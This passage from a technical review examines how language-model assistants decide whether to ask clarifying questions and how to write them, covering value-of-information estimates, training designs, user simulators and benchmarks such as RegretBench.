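A generator will always produce something, so a system needs a way to reject every candidate. CONTRA gives a language model the remaining questions and the conversation so far, and the model either picks one to ask or stops asking. Before this step, the questions that passed all the checks had 21.6% precision and 50.2% recall. The questions asked in the conversations had 45.4% precision and 38.0% recall. Some of the drop in recall comes from the limit of five questions, but the model clearly left out many that were unnecessary or that earlier answers had settled.

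AskWise stops asking when every remaining combination of query and data correction gives the same result, even if some choices are still open. In 120 simulated sales tasks, it averaged about 0.8 questions per conversation and was always right. Asking about every open choice took four questions, 79% of which made no difference. The result is guaranteed to be right only if the true meaning is among the candidates and the user answers truthfully.

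Ge and colleagues' assistant keeps a list of missing information, but its language model can stop asking questions while gaps remain on the list. With free-form questions, the assistant stopped too early in 40.6% of conversations. Requiring it to fill every listed gap first would prevent some of these failures but could add many needless questions, and the model may have failed to list some gaps at all.

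The VoI rule compares the highest estimated value of any question with the penalty for asking. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is likely to be too high, because a system that picks the maximum tends to pick a question whose value it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose there are m candidates, each with a true net value of zero after the penalty, and the system's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. All the estimates are below a value x with probability Φ(x/s)^m, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The average of the highest estimate is therefore:

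E[highest] = s ∫ x · m φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

With ten candidate questions that are all worth nothing, the highest estimated gain averages about 1.54s, and at least one estimate is positive 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose each question has a VoI of zero and asking it carries a penalty of 0.1, so its true net value is −0.1. If s is also 0.1, a single candidate has a 16% chance of seeming worthwhile. The last column of the table shows how quickly that chance grows with more candidates.

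| Candidates | Average highest estimate when all are worth zero | Chance of asking a useless question that costs 0.1 (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87s | 97% |

Improving the generator by having it write more candidates may therefore lead the system to ask more needless questions. This effect could have contributed to the inflated VoI estimates in Dong and colleagues' animal game, where the prompt called for five questions at each turn.

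Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same model produces all the estimates from the same list of intents. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 1.54s to 1.09s. The shared part of the error remains, and it raises or lowers the estimates for all the candidates together.

One correction is to choose the best candidate with one set of simulated answers, then estimate its value again with a new set. The errors in the new set didn't influence the choice, so they don't bias the winner's estimate upward. In the example with ten useless questions, deciding by the second estimate cuts the chance of asking from 82% to 16%. This method doesn't correct errors that both sets share, such as a missing intent.

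The other correction is to pull each estimate towards the average value of the questions the generator usually writes. If those values have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of t, and both they and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

corrected = μ + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (estimate − μ)

If the typical question has a net value of −0.05, with t = 0.05 and s = 0.1, an estimate of 0.10 becomes −0.02 and the assistant should act. It should ask only if the original estimate is above 0.20. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of the questions when all the estimates are equally noisy, so it then affects only whether to ask.

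Most tests of question writing would not reveal the problem. BED-LLM asks questions until it reaches the limit or finds the answer, so only the ranking of candidate questions matters. In one example, it ranked five candidates the same way with 10 sampled intents as with 85, although the estimates needed more samples to settle. This suggests that a small sample can be enough for choosing a question, but the decision to ask or act depends on the size of the estimate. CLAIM also avoids the problem, because it decides whether to ask before it estimates any question's value, but it then has to ask even if all three of its candidates are poor.

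### Revising the intents after an unexpected answer

If the assistant asks "New York or Minnesota?" and the user replies "Neither, the one in Kent", the assistant's list of intents is missing the one the user meant. Bayes' rule can't fix this, because an intent with a probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the user says.

Answers that fit none of the offered options are common enough to plan for. Ge and colleagues' basic assistant offered three options with each question, and none fitted in 132 of 1,129 cases (about 12%). A fourth option let the simulated user type a correction, and the user chose it in all of these cases. Without that option, the user had to pick the closest wrong answer, and the share of conversations that covered every important requirement fell from 50.6% to 44.7%.

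A system also has to add the new meaning to its list. BED-LLM writes new candidates at every turn, so Kent can appear once the user has mentioned it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which uses a similar method for Twenty Questions, calls adding candidates mid-game a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, since a language model cannot list every possible target with its probability at the start. BALAR adds possibilities when it is still much too uncertain to decide confidently. This trigger is sensible when the existing intents explain the answers poorly, but it can miss cases where the system is confident and wrong.

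Another possible signal is the overall probability the system gave the answer it received, p(y | q, b) in the VoI formula. A very low value means that none of the likely intents predicted the answer. The assistant could also reserve, say, 10% of the probability for "something else" from the start. The reply about Kent would then move most of the belief to that entry and prompt the assistant to look for new meanings, and Bayes' rule would still apply to the rest.

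An unexpected answer may also be a mistake or a misunderstanding. BED-LLM is vulnerable to such errors because it checks every new candidate against all earlier answers. If the model assigns even one of the user's replies a probability below 20% given the true intent, that intent can't return to the list unless the model's estimate changes. Keeping unlikely intents at a low probability would let later answers restore them.

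### The cost of searching, and how to avoid it

All these steps take computing time while the user waits. With 15 questions and 15 intents, BED-LLM needs 225 predictions per turn just to compare its candidates. BED-LLM took 2 hours and 29 minutes to play all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 26 minutes when the model simply asked questions. A version that predicted the intent from each possible answer, instead of the answer from each intent, took more than 41 hours and succeeded less often.

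CONTRA's behaviour test requires six programs for every question that reaches it. Fang and colleagues reduced this work by having the language model choose one question and testing only that one. If the question fails, the model chooses another. This reduced the number of candidate questions tested by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by at most 1.8 percentage points for three of the four language models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, slightly below the best competing method.

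Developers can also run the search in advance and train a model on the results, which researchers call amortisation. In CLAIM, finding one question can take up to 25 calls to language models, and producing 1,000 training examples used about 5.7 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The trained model needs only one call per request. It was more accurate at deciding whether to ask than the process that produced its training examples, scoring 81.9% to that process's 72.0% on ClariLM-test and 65.2% to 59.6% on CLAMBER. It also asked about the right detail more often than that process on those two test sets, but less often on IN3. It handles only one question per request, so it doesn't have to track earlier answers.

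Hartmann and colleagues amortised the search over a whole conversation. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on Twenty Questions, with rewards for a question's EIG and for reaching the right answer soon afterwards. The trained models ask questions without listing intents or comparing candidates, and were 25 to 36 times faster than the researchers' version of BED-LLM.

The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants, two categories it was not trained on. It beat BED-LLM on animals but not on plants. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

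Little of this carried over to MediQ, a simulated medical interview in which the model also decides when it has enough information to answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy hardly changed, and its share of wrong answers rose slightly, from 20.7% to 22.2%.

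## Should one model both decide and write?

Yang and colleagues used a process with separate steps to train CLAIM, a single model that both decides whether to ask and writes the question. Developers can instead build an assistant in which one part decides and another writes. Both arrangements have some experimental support, though no experiment compares them cleanly.

### A frozen writer and a trained chooser

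Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, argue for separate parts using a game based on shopping dialogues. A customer says something like "How much does that one over there cost?", and the assistant must work out which object the customer means. It sees the conversation so far and a list of possible objects, with each one's brand, price, size, rating and position. It can ask about one attribute at a time, up to three times, or name an object and end the game. A scripted user always answers truthfully.

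Naming the right object earns 1, naming a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The average reward is therefore:

reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or cannot be settled.

The system, BACE, starts from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained it to imitate an oracle that knows the right object and always asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates. They then froze the model's weights. At each turn, the model writes one question and one answer. A program rules out objects that don't fit the user's replies, and a small chooser estimates the rewards for asking and answering and picks the better option. Only the chooser learns from the game's rewards.

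Khebour and Krishnaswamy froze the writer because, in a single model, correcting a decision also changes the weights that produce the wording. Suppose the Rochester assistant asks "New York or Minnesota?" after the user has already named the state. The question is well written but unnecessary, so training makes those words less likely, and the assistant may ask a worse question or none the next time a user leaves out the state. Training that rewards good questions can also make all questions more likely, even when the assistant should act.

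The researchers compared BACE with two reinforcement learning methods, which train a model on the rewards its actions receive. GRPO runs each conversation four times and reinforces everything the model wrote in the better attempts, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. ArCHer adds a critic that estimates the value of each turn. In the version they tested, the critic also chooses between asking and answering, but training also changes the model that writes.

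All the trained methods started from the same imitation model. The last two columns show how often each method named the right object after exactly as many questions as the oracle.

| Method | Reward | Accuracy | Questions per episode | Right and on time, two questions needed | Right and on time, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 78.2% | 0.79 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
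| Imitating the oracle | 0.938 | 99.0% | 0.43 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 0.39 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 0.40 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 0.43 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The rewards are close because nine in ten episodes need at most one question. GRPO and ArCHer fell behind on the longer episodes, usually by answering when they needed to ask one more question. GRPO's five training runs also varied. The worst scored 0.881 because it mostly stopped asking second questions partway through training.

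The training seems to have damaged the decision more than the writing. GRPO's questions removed an average of 1.59 bits of uncertainty and ArCHer's 1.57, compared with 1.50 for BACE's. In earlier attempts, however, ArCHer's writer began repeating itself within a few rounds of training. Training only the critic for the first ten rounds stopped this.

It is also unclear how much of BACE's advantage comes from separating deciding from writing, because BACE also has a program that tracks which objects are still possible. GRPO and ArCHer have to work this out from the conversation. When the researchers gave a trained chooser information computed as if no object had been ruled out, 220 of its 690 decisions changed. They did not give GRPO or ArCHer the tracker's output, which might have reduced how often those models stopped too early.

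### How much did the chooser learn?

Imitating the oracle scored 0.002 less than BACE. Imitation requires the oracle's choice at every step, while training BACE's chooser requires only the final result. However, BACE's writer was itself first trained by imitation. On one graphics processor, BACE took 18 to 19 hours to train in addition to the imitation stage, compared with about 3.5 hours for GRPO and 5 for ArCHer.

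More than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one object remained. That rule fits in one line of code and would probably have scored about the same. It works because of the game's rewards. With two objects left, a guess has an expected reward of 0, while a question that identifies the right object leads to 0.9. Guessing would be better only if the penalty for a question exceeded 1, so the game rarely requires a system to weigh an interruption against a mistake.

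The list of objects makes it even easier to decide whether to ask. When a request is clear, the list contains only one object, so the assistant only has to check the list's length. A deployed shopping assistant would have to find the possible objects itself, and its customers would sometimes give vague or wrong answers.

### Deciding before there is a question

BACE's chooser sees the question before it decides. Some other systems with separate parts decide before writing a question. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a system for questions about pictures, has a controller that decides whether to ask, a second part that writes the question and a third that answers. In *PassiveQA* (2026), a planner decides and passes the request to a writer or an answerer, neither of which has to reconsider the decision. Every question the writer produced in the evaluation was properly formed.

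A well-formed question can still be useless, and a controller that decides to ask before the question is written, as in CLAM, can't withhold it. A separate decision-maker therefore needs the question, or at least an estimate of its value, before deciding whether to ask.

### Separate rewards for one model

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train one model to both decide when to ask and write the question, with a separate reward for each. Their method, CIGAsk, uses PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about companies' financial reports. A user might ask for an amount without giving the year when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

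The reward has three parts:

- **Answer quality.** This is an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one.
- **When to ask.** The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for answering one without asking, or for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra.
- **How useful the question is.** A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The question earns 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

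For example, if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, this part of the question's reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. Training then rescales it separately from the other two parts.

Li and colleagues removed the last two parts in turn and tested each version on 1,952 requests.

| Version | Answer score | Answer score when the model asked | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
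|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the "when to ask" part | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the usefulness part | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model rarely asked questions without the first of these rewards. It still asked often without the second, but its answers after a question were worse. The middle column reflects both the quality of the questions and which requests each version chose to ask about.

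Training the model to decide when to ask also seems to have improved the questions it wrote. Removing the "when to ask" reward roughly doubled the share of questions that failed, often because the model made up the user's reply or restated the request instead of asking anything. Khebour and Krishnaswamy warn of the opposite effect.

The full version still asks many needless questions. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. If the test requests have the same mix, about three in five of CIGAsk's questions were about clear requests. The usefulness reward may encourage this, since a reply can make the correct answer more likely even when the request was clear.

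Even this joint design depends on a frozen copy of the model to score its questions. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. The method also needs training data that labels each request as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

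Imitation worked well in the shopping game but failed here. After training on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions, the model never asked one. The shopping model had far more examples, and it could tell from the length of the object list when to ask.

### Judging a question by what happens next

A model can also learn both when to ask and what to ask from a single comparison. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect, as Su and Cardie do, that raters' preference for direct answers makes models less likely to ask. Raters usually compare responses without seeing how the conversation continues, so a complete answer looks better than a question even if the answer is based on a guess.

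Their method continues the conversation before rating the response. A simulated user for each meaning of the request replies to the question, the system answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer gets the same kind of score without the extra turn. In the Rochester example, with one user for each city, the scores would be:

| First response | New York user | Minnesota user | Score |
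|---|---|---|---|
| Names a hotel in New York | Right | Wrong | 1/2 |
| "New York or Minnesota?" | Right | Right | 2/2 |
| "Do you want breakfast?" | Right | Wrong | 1/2 |

The direct answer wins ties, so training favours the city question over naming a hotel, and naming a hotel over the breakfast question. If the system couldn't find a hotel in Minnesota even after the user asked for one, the city question would also score 1/2 and lose to the direct answer. The label therefore depends on whether the question is good, whether it is needed and whether the system can use the reply. It doesn't account for how much the question interrupts the user, since any gain in accuracy is enough to justify asking.

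Zhang and colleagues tested this on AmbigQA with three language models. When the models always asked, training them on these labels gave answer scores of 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100. Training them on labels from a standard reward model, which judges a question without seeing the rest of the conversation, gave 28.3 to 30.9. In this test a separate model always answered after the user's reply, so the difference came from the questions.

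Another version learned to choose between asking and answering. An experiment with Llama 2 compared this version's decisions with those of a separate model trained only to predict when clarification was needed. The same model wrote the questions and direct answers in every case.

| Who decides | Agrees with human labels of ambiguity | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| The model that writes the question | 53.7% | 24.3 |
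| A separate predictor | 59.0% | 23.9 |
| Random choice | 52.1% | 23.4 |

The separate predictor was better at recognising ambiguity, but its decisions led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the joint model not asking when it could not make good use of the reply. That is an advantage of joint training, and Zhang and Choi's experiments with oracle-written questions also showed that ambiguity alone is a poor guide to when clarification helps. But the joint model leads the predictor by only 0.4 points, and even a random choice is only 0.9 points behind.

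Combining the model that writes the question with the model that answers after the reply lowered scores by 1.9 to 4.1 points compared with using two separate models. However, Zhang and colleagues combined them by merging the trained changes to their weights, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained for both tasks from the start.

*CLEAT* (2026) defines a question's value by comparing what the current model achieves after a clarification with what it achieves by continuing without one, so the value depends on how the model uses the answer. The same question can be valuable to one model and worthless to another, even if both would act identically without an answer. CLEAT keeps updating its estimates as the model that performs the task improves, whereas a fixed chooser could keep asking questions that the improved model no longer needs.

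### Training the writer on search results

*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapts how questions are written but doesn't train the decision of when to ask them. The system helps people search a database of 1,877 books for one they only vaguely remember, and it always asks nine questions.

To create training examples, GPT-3.5 writes a pool of questions at each turn, then answers them as a user who vaguely remembers the right book. The search engine runs again with each answer. The researchers keep a question only if the right book then ranks in the top ten or has risen by ten places. They train a small model to write questions like these. The model sees the leading search results as well as the conversation, so it can ask about how they differ. In use, it writes one question per turn instead of choosing from a pool.

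After nine questions, CLARINET ranked the right book first in 58.5% of searches. Choosing questions from a pool by expected information gain (EIG) achieved 48.9%, and choosing the question expected to change the system's belief most achieved 50.0%. CLARINET also asked fewer yes/no questions and more about characters and events, which suggests that it had learned to ask for information its search engine could use.

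If a search instead counts as successful when the right book ranked first at any turn, the belief-change method led CLARINET, 77.7% to 76.4%. CLARINET therefore ranked the right book first at some point but not at the end in about 18% of searches, compared with about 28% for the belief-change method. A good rule for when to stop could have prevented many of these losses, and might have helped the belief-change method more than CLARINET.

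### When training leads to too many questions

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward a model for asking about specific missing facts. They took questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, had a language model remove important details, and kept a list of what was missing. During training, another language model checks each response against the list:

| Response | Reward |
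|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

AskBench tests models on incomplete questions and on questions that contain false claims. On the incomplete questions, the trained model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers the model gave only after obtaining every missing fact rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. It asked a needless question in 3% of conversations.

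On IN3, a different set of tasks, the model asked about 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The reported figures all fit a test with just eight clear tasks, so this drop may amount to three tasks. The training would still lead one to expect a drop, because every training question had something missing or blurred and the largest penalty was for answering early. The model therefore had little reason to learn to recognize a complete request.

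Zhao and colleagues trained another version to challenge false claims in users' questions. It asked at least one needless question in 46.3% of conversations about such claims, up from 0.8% before training. Rewarding good questions can therefore make a model ask too many questions, unless the training also includes clear requests and penalizes questions about them, as CIGAsk's training does.

### Telling the model what a question costs

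A trained policy usually has the cost of a question built into its weights. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead put the cost in the prompt, along with a cost for each word of the answer. The model can ask one question, answer directly, or answer for several possible meanings at once. Its reward is:

reward = answer score − α × number of questions − β × words in the answer

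Before training, asking a question about every ambiguous request in PACIFIC raised the answer score from 52 to 63 out of 100. This average gain justifies asking if the penalty per question is 2 points, but not if it is 20. Long answers involve a similar trade-off. They may suit a large screen better than a voice assistant, so β should be higher for voice assistants.

Training uses three values for each cost. For every request and pair of costs, the researchers simulate many conversations and find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward. They then train the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence and repeat the process twice with the improved model. Because the training examples include the text as well as the action, the model also learns which questions work.

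The trained model asked questions less often as α rose and gave multiple answers less often as β rose, including at penalties it had not seen in training. Describing the penalties to the untrained model didn't work. On AmbigQA, it asked more questions when the penalty for asking increased.

On PACIFIC's ambiguous requests, the trained model earned an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. On clear requests, it earned 65.7, compared with 46.9 for always asking and 56.9 for always answering directly. An oracle that picked the best sequence of actions with hindsight earned 65.2 on ambiguous requests and 71.0 on clear ones, so the model still made some poor choices.

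This approach could help an assistant that both recommends films and buys plane tickets, because a single confidence threshold does not suit both tasks. Only the ratio of the costs to the value of a right answer matters, so a developer could represent a purchase with ten times the stakes by dividing both costs by ten. Berant and colleagues leave inferring the costs from a user's behaviour to future work. A system that calculates VoI explicitly needs no training to handle a new cost, because the developer can change the number it subtracts, but it does need good estimates of the question's value.

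### What does each design make easier?

Failures are easier to trace when one part of the system decides whether to ask and another writes the question. In one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's examples, the customer could have meant any of 39 objects. BACE asked which side of the scene the object was on, then whether it was in the top or bottom half, and then about the side again. It then guessed wrongly from the ten remaining objects. Asking a third question was the right decision, but the question itself was a repeat, so a developer would know to fix the part that writes questions, not the part that decides when to ask.

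The same separation lets developers replace one part at a time, as Grand and colleagues did with their Battleship modules. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) reports a document search experiment in which researchers swapped the signals indicating whether the system has enough information, without changing the part that acts on them. Khebour and Krishnaswamy replaced BACE's writer with a weaker one, which scored 0.908 by itself and 0.945 with a chooser trained for it on 2,000 episodes. The new writer needed its own chooser, so the parts were not fully interchangeable.

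Keeping one part the same also makes comparisons fairer. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) pairs every question-asking model with the same database solver, because a better solver can raise the success rate even if the questions are no better.

Joint training helps the decision to ask and the wording of the question adapt to each other and to the model that uses the answers. A jointly trained model can learn to ask only when it has a good question and can act on the reply, without developers specifying how those abilities interact. But a change to the reward, the simulated user or the answering model can alter both the decision and the wording, so developers have to test everything again.

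None of these experiments trained the same model both ways with the same information, so they don't establish which design performs better. Practical requirements may matter more. A clinic that allows only approved questions needs a separate component to decide when to ask, because it cannot let training change the wording. An assistant that helps with Valentine's Day cards has more to gain from joint training, because the value of asking depends heavily on which question it generates.

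Developers can also combine the two approaches by training one model to decide and write, then freezing it and giving the decision to a separate chooser. BACE did this with a writer that had learned both tasks by imitating the oracle. A model trained with CIGAsk's rewards could be the starting point instead. A developer could then adjust the chooser for a new penalty on asking without changing the questions, but would have to retrain the chooser whenever the writer changed.

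## How can freely written questions be tested?

Researchers cannot use recorded answers like Qulac's to test a system that writes its own questions, because nobody has answered those questions. Recruiting people to answer each one is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a user simulator, usually a language model that is given the user's hidden intent. The test results then depend on how the simulator answers.

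### Simulators that reveal too much or too little

A simulator has access to everything the system is trying to find out, and it may reveal it without being asked. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a language model answered questions on behalf of a person with certain goals, and it often listed every goal. If "Can you tell me more?" always brings the reply "I mean Rochester, Minnesota, for two nights in May", a vague question scores as well as a precise one.

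Simulated users that reveal too much do more harm in training than in testing, because the system can learn to rely on the leaked information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write questions for assistants that serve shop and airline customers. They warn that an overly helpful simulator lets the model earn high rewards without learning to ask well. Their simulator reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant.

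Researchers can also control a simulated user's replies with rules. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), each hidden detail has trigger keywords, and the simulated user releases the detail only if the question matches them in meaning. "Which city and what occasion?" releases two details at once, so a system doesn't lose credit for combining questions. *MultiVerse* (2026) restricts its simulator to clarification and cites evidence that constraints help. The developers of a customer-service test found errors in 40–47% of conversations with a simulator they had inherited, but in 16% of those in a new domain where they constrained the simulated user more tightly.

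Instructions alone may not stop a simulator from revealing too much. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulator to give one detail at a time, then audited 667 of its answers to one assistant. Of these, 31% contained two or more hidden details. The simulator rarely volunteered anything off topic, but the assistant had asked specifically for only 18% of the details it received and had only named the topic for another 81%. A person asked a general question about the table in a picture might not think to mention the type of wood.

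*LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultation systems, includes a useful check for whether its simulator reveals facts too easily. For each case, two legal experts wrote a direct question about a missing fact, an indirect one in everyday language, and a broad one that only mentioned the relevant legal concept. The simulator should reveal the fact in reply to the first two but not the third. As intended, the broad questions rarely brought out hidden facts.

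A simulator can also make good questions look useless. Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with simulators of different sizes and checked two of them on eight ambiguous requests. The 7-billion-parameter simulator's replies fitted the intended meaning all eight times, while the 3-billion-parameter simulator's replies fitted it only once. When trained with the smaller simulator, CIGAsk learned to ask about far fewer ambiguous requests, probably because even its relevant questions often went unrewarded.

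### How do simulated users compare with people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants in which a simulator normally plays the customer. The people and the simulators played the same customers, with the same assistant, in 165 tasks.

The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and gave more of their information at the start. They showed little real uncertainty, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

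These differences especially affect tests of clarification. A simulated user who gives all the details at the start leaves little to ask about, and one who never gets annoyed makes needless questions look harmless. Simulated users' ratings can't replace a measure of annoyance either, since GPT-5.1 rated the assistant too highly by 18% of the scale. The human participants followed written roles, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators.

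Training a model on how users write does not clearly solve the problem. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that a GPT-4o assistant did worse with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write users' messages, than with ordinary language models playing the user. The paper attributes the drop to more realistic conversations. But UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the user's original intent, which would make any assistant's task harder. On Zhou and colleagues' index, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2.

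Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and human answers directly in *AGENT-CQ*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from ClariQ that already had human answers. Human raters liked the two kinds of answer about equally, preferring the simulated one overall in 41.8% of pairs and the human one in 39.9%. The simulated answers were longer, averaging 13.2 words against 8.2.

The human answers were nevertheless more useful to search engines. The table shows how often the top result was relevant.

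| Search method | With simulated answers | With human answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| T5 | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama-Ranker | 45.6% | 48.8% |

Siro and colleagues suggest that people reused more words from the original request than the simulator did. The simulator therefore made these questions look slightly less useful than they were. This is the opposite of the effect in τ-bench, so researchers can't assume that simulated users always make a system look better.

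### Deleting a fact and asking for it back

Another approach lets a system write any question but limits the possible replies. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) call this fact-level masking in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*. They start with trivia problems that require several facts and delete one fact from each. For example, a model must give the birth date of the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes". The problem includes the fact that Terry Riley was the composer but omits the sentence that gives his date of birth.

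The test has four steps:

1. The model being tested reads the incomplete problem and writes a question.
2. A second model replies by choosing one sentence from a list. The list contains the deleted fact, the other relevant facts and about 39 irrelevant ones.
3. A third model tries to solve the problem with that sentence added.
4. The researchers compare its answer with what it achieves when the fact is missing and when all the facts are present.

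The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the question recovers:

recovery = 100 × [F1(with reply) − F1(fact missing)] / [F1(all facts) − F1(fact missing)]

F1 is a word-overlap score, as in CIGAsk's reward, but out of 100. On 400 test problems, F1 was 53.0 with the fact missing and 71.7 with all the facts. GPT-4o's questions raised it to 61.6, recovering 46.2% of the gap, while questions written by one of the researchers recovered 84.4%. In one of GPT-4o's failures, the problem required the dates of Nixon's presidency, but GPT-4o asked which president it was, even though the text already named him.

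The model that chose the replies also affected the scores. A dummy system that repeated the original problem as its question recovered 29.6%, while Llama 3 recovered 11.8%. On the full set of 7,404 problems, Llama 3 did slightly better, recovering 26.9% against the dummy's 22.5%. Toles and colleagues suspect that the answering model favoured sentences that shared words with the question. Such tests need a dummy baseline, because without one a recovery of 20% would look like evidence of skill.

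Measuring how often a model's questions retrieve the deleted fact is also a poor substitute for measuring the final answer. Toles and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on its own questions that had retrieved the deleted fact. The trained model retrieved that fact more often than GPT-4o (45.3% vs. 36.2%) but improved fewer answers (72 vs. 80).

Fact-level masking measures little besides question generation. Information is always missing, the system asks exactly once, and asking carries no penalty, so the system never has to decide whether to ask or act.

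### Scoring the whole conversation by regret

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) includes the decision of when to ask in its benchmark, RegretBench. Each request has a hidden list of possible intents and a list of details that distinguish them, such as a contestant's gender. The system can ask up to five times, in its own words. A program matches each question to the closest detail on the list or marks it as unsupported, and a simulated user replies.

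The reward for a conversation is:

R = (1 if the system identifies the intent, otherwise 0) − cost − penalties

The cost is proportional to the number of tokens the system produces. Penalties apply to unsupported questions, to questions asked after the intent is already clear, and to some unhelpful replies from the user. Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that chooses directly from the list of details:

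regret = R(planner) − R(system)

Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. This normalised regret is 0 if a system matches the planner, 1 if it does only as well as the best immediate answer, and above 1 if it does worse than that. The table shows some results on factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Intent identified | Questions | Cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
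|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.584 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the intent as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, so it had almost no advantage over answering immediately. K2-Think asked three times as many questions as Gemini, but its cost was 33 times as high. Most of its loss therefore came from the length of its output, which makes its result less useful for judging its questions.

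Adding each model's reward to its unnormalised regret gives the planner's reward, which is between 0.995 and 0.998 for all five models. The planner thus identifies almost every intent with almost no penalty, because it has the lists of intents and details, which the models don't have. The regret therefore combines the loss from poor decisions with the loss from not having the lists, and doesn't show whether a model asked at the wrong time or asked the wrong thing.

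The results also depend on the user and the task. When the simulated user became contradictory, Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.566 to 0.400, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 0.565 to 0.490. On product searches, Maverick had the lowest normalised regret of three models, but at 0.99 it barely improved on recommending something immediately.

Ta and colleagues acknowledge that their program may mark a useful question as unsupported, and they have not yet compared the simulated users with people. They also removed requests with one dominant meaning, so RegretBench tests whether a system stops asking in time but hardly tests whether it avoids asking about clear requests.

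### Scoring the decision and the answer separately

A single reward can hide where a system went wrong. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) instead reports two figures for PACIFIC, the financial questions used to train CIGAsk. The first is how often the model correctly chooses between asking and answering, and the second is how often its final answer is right when that choice was correct.

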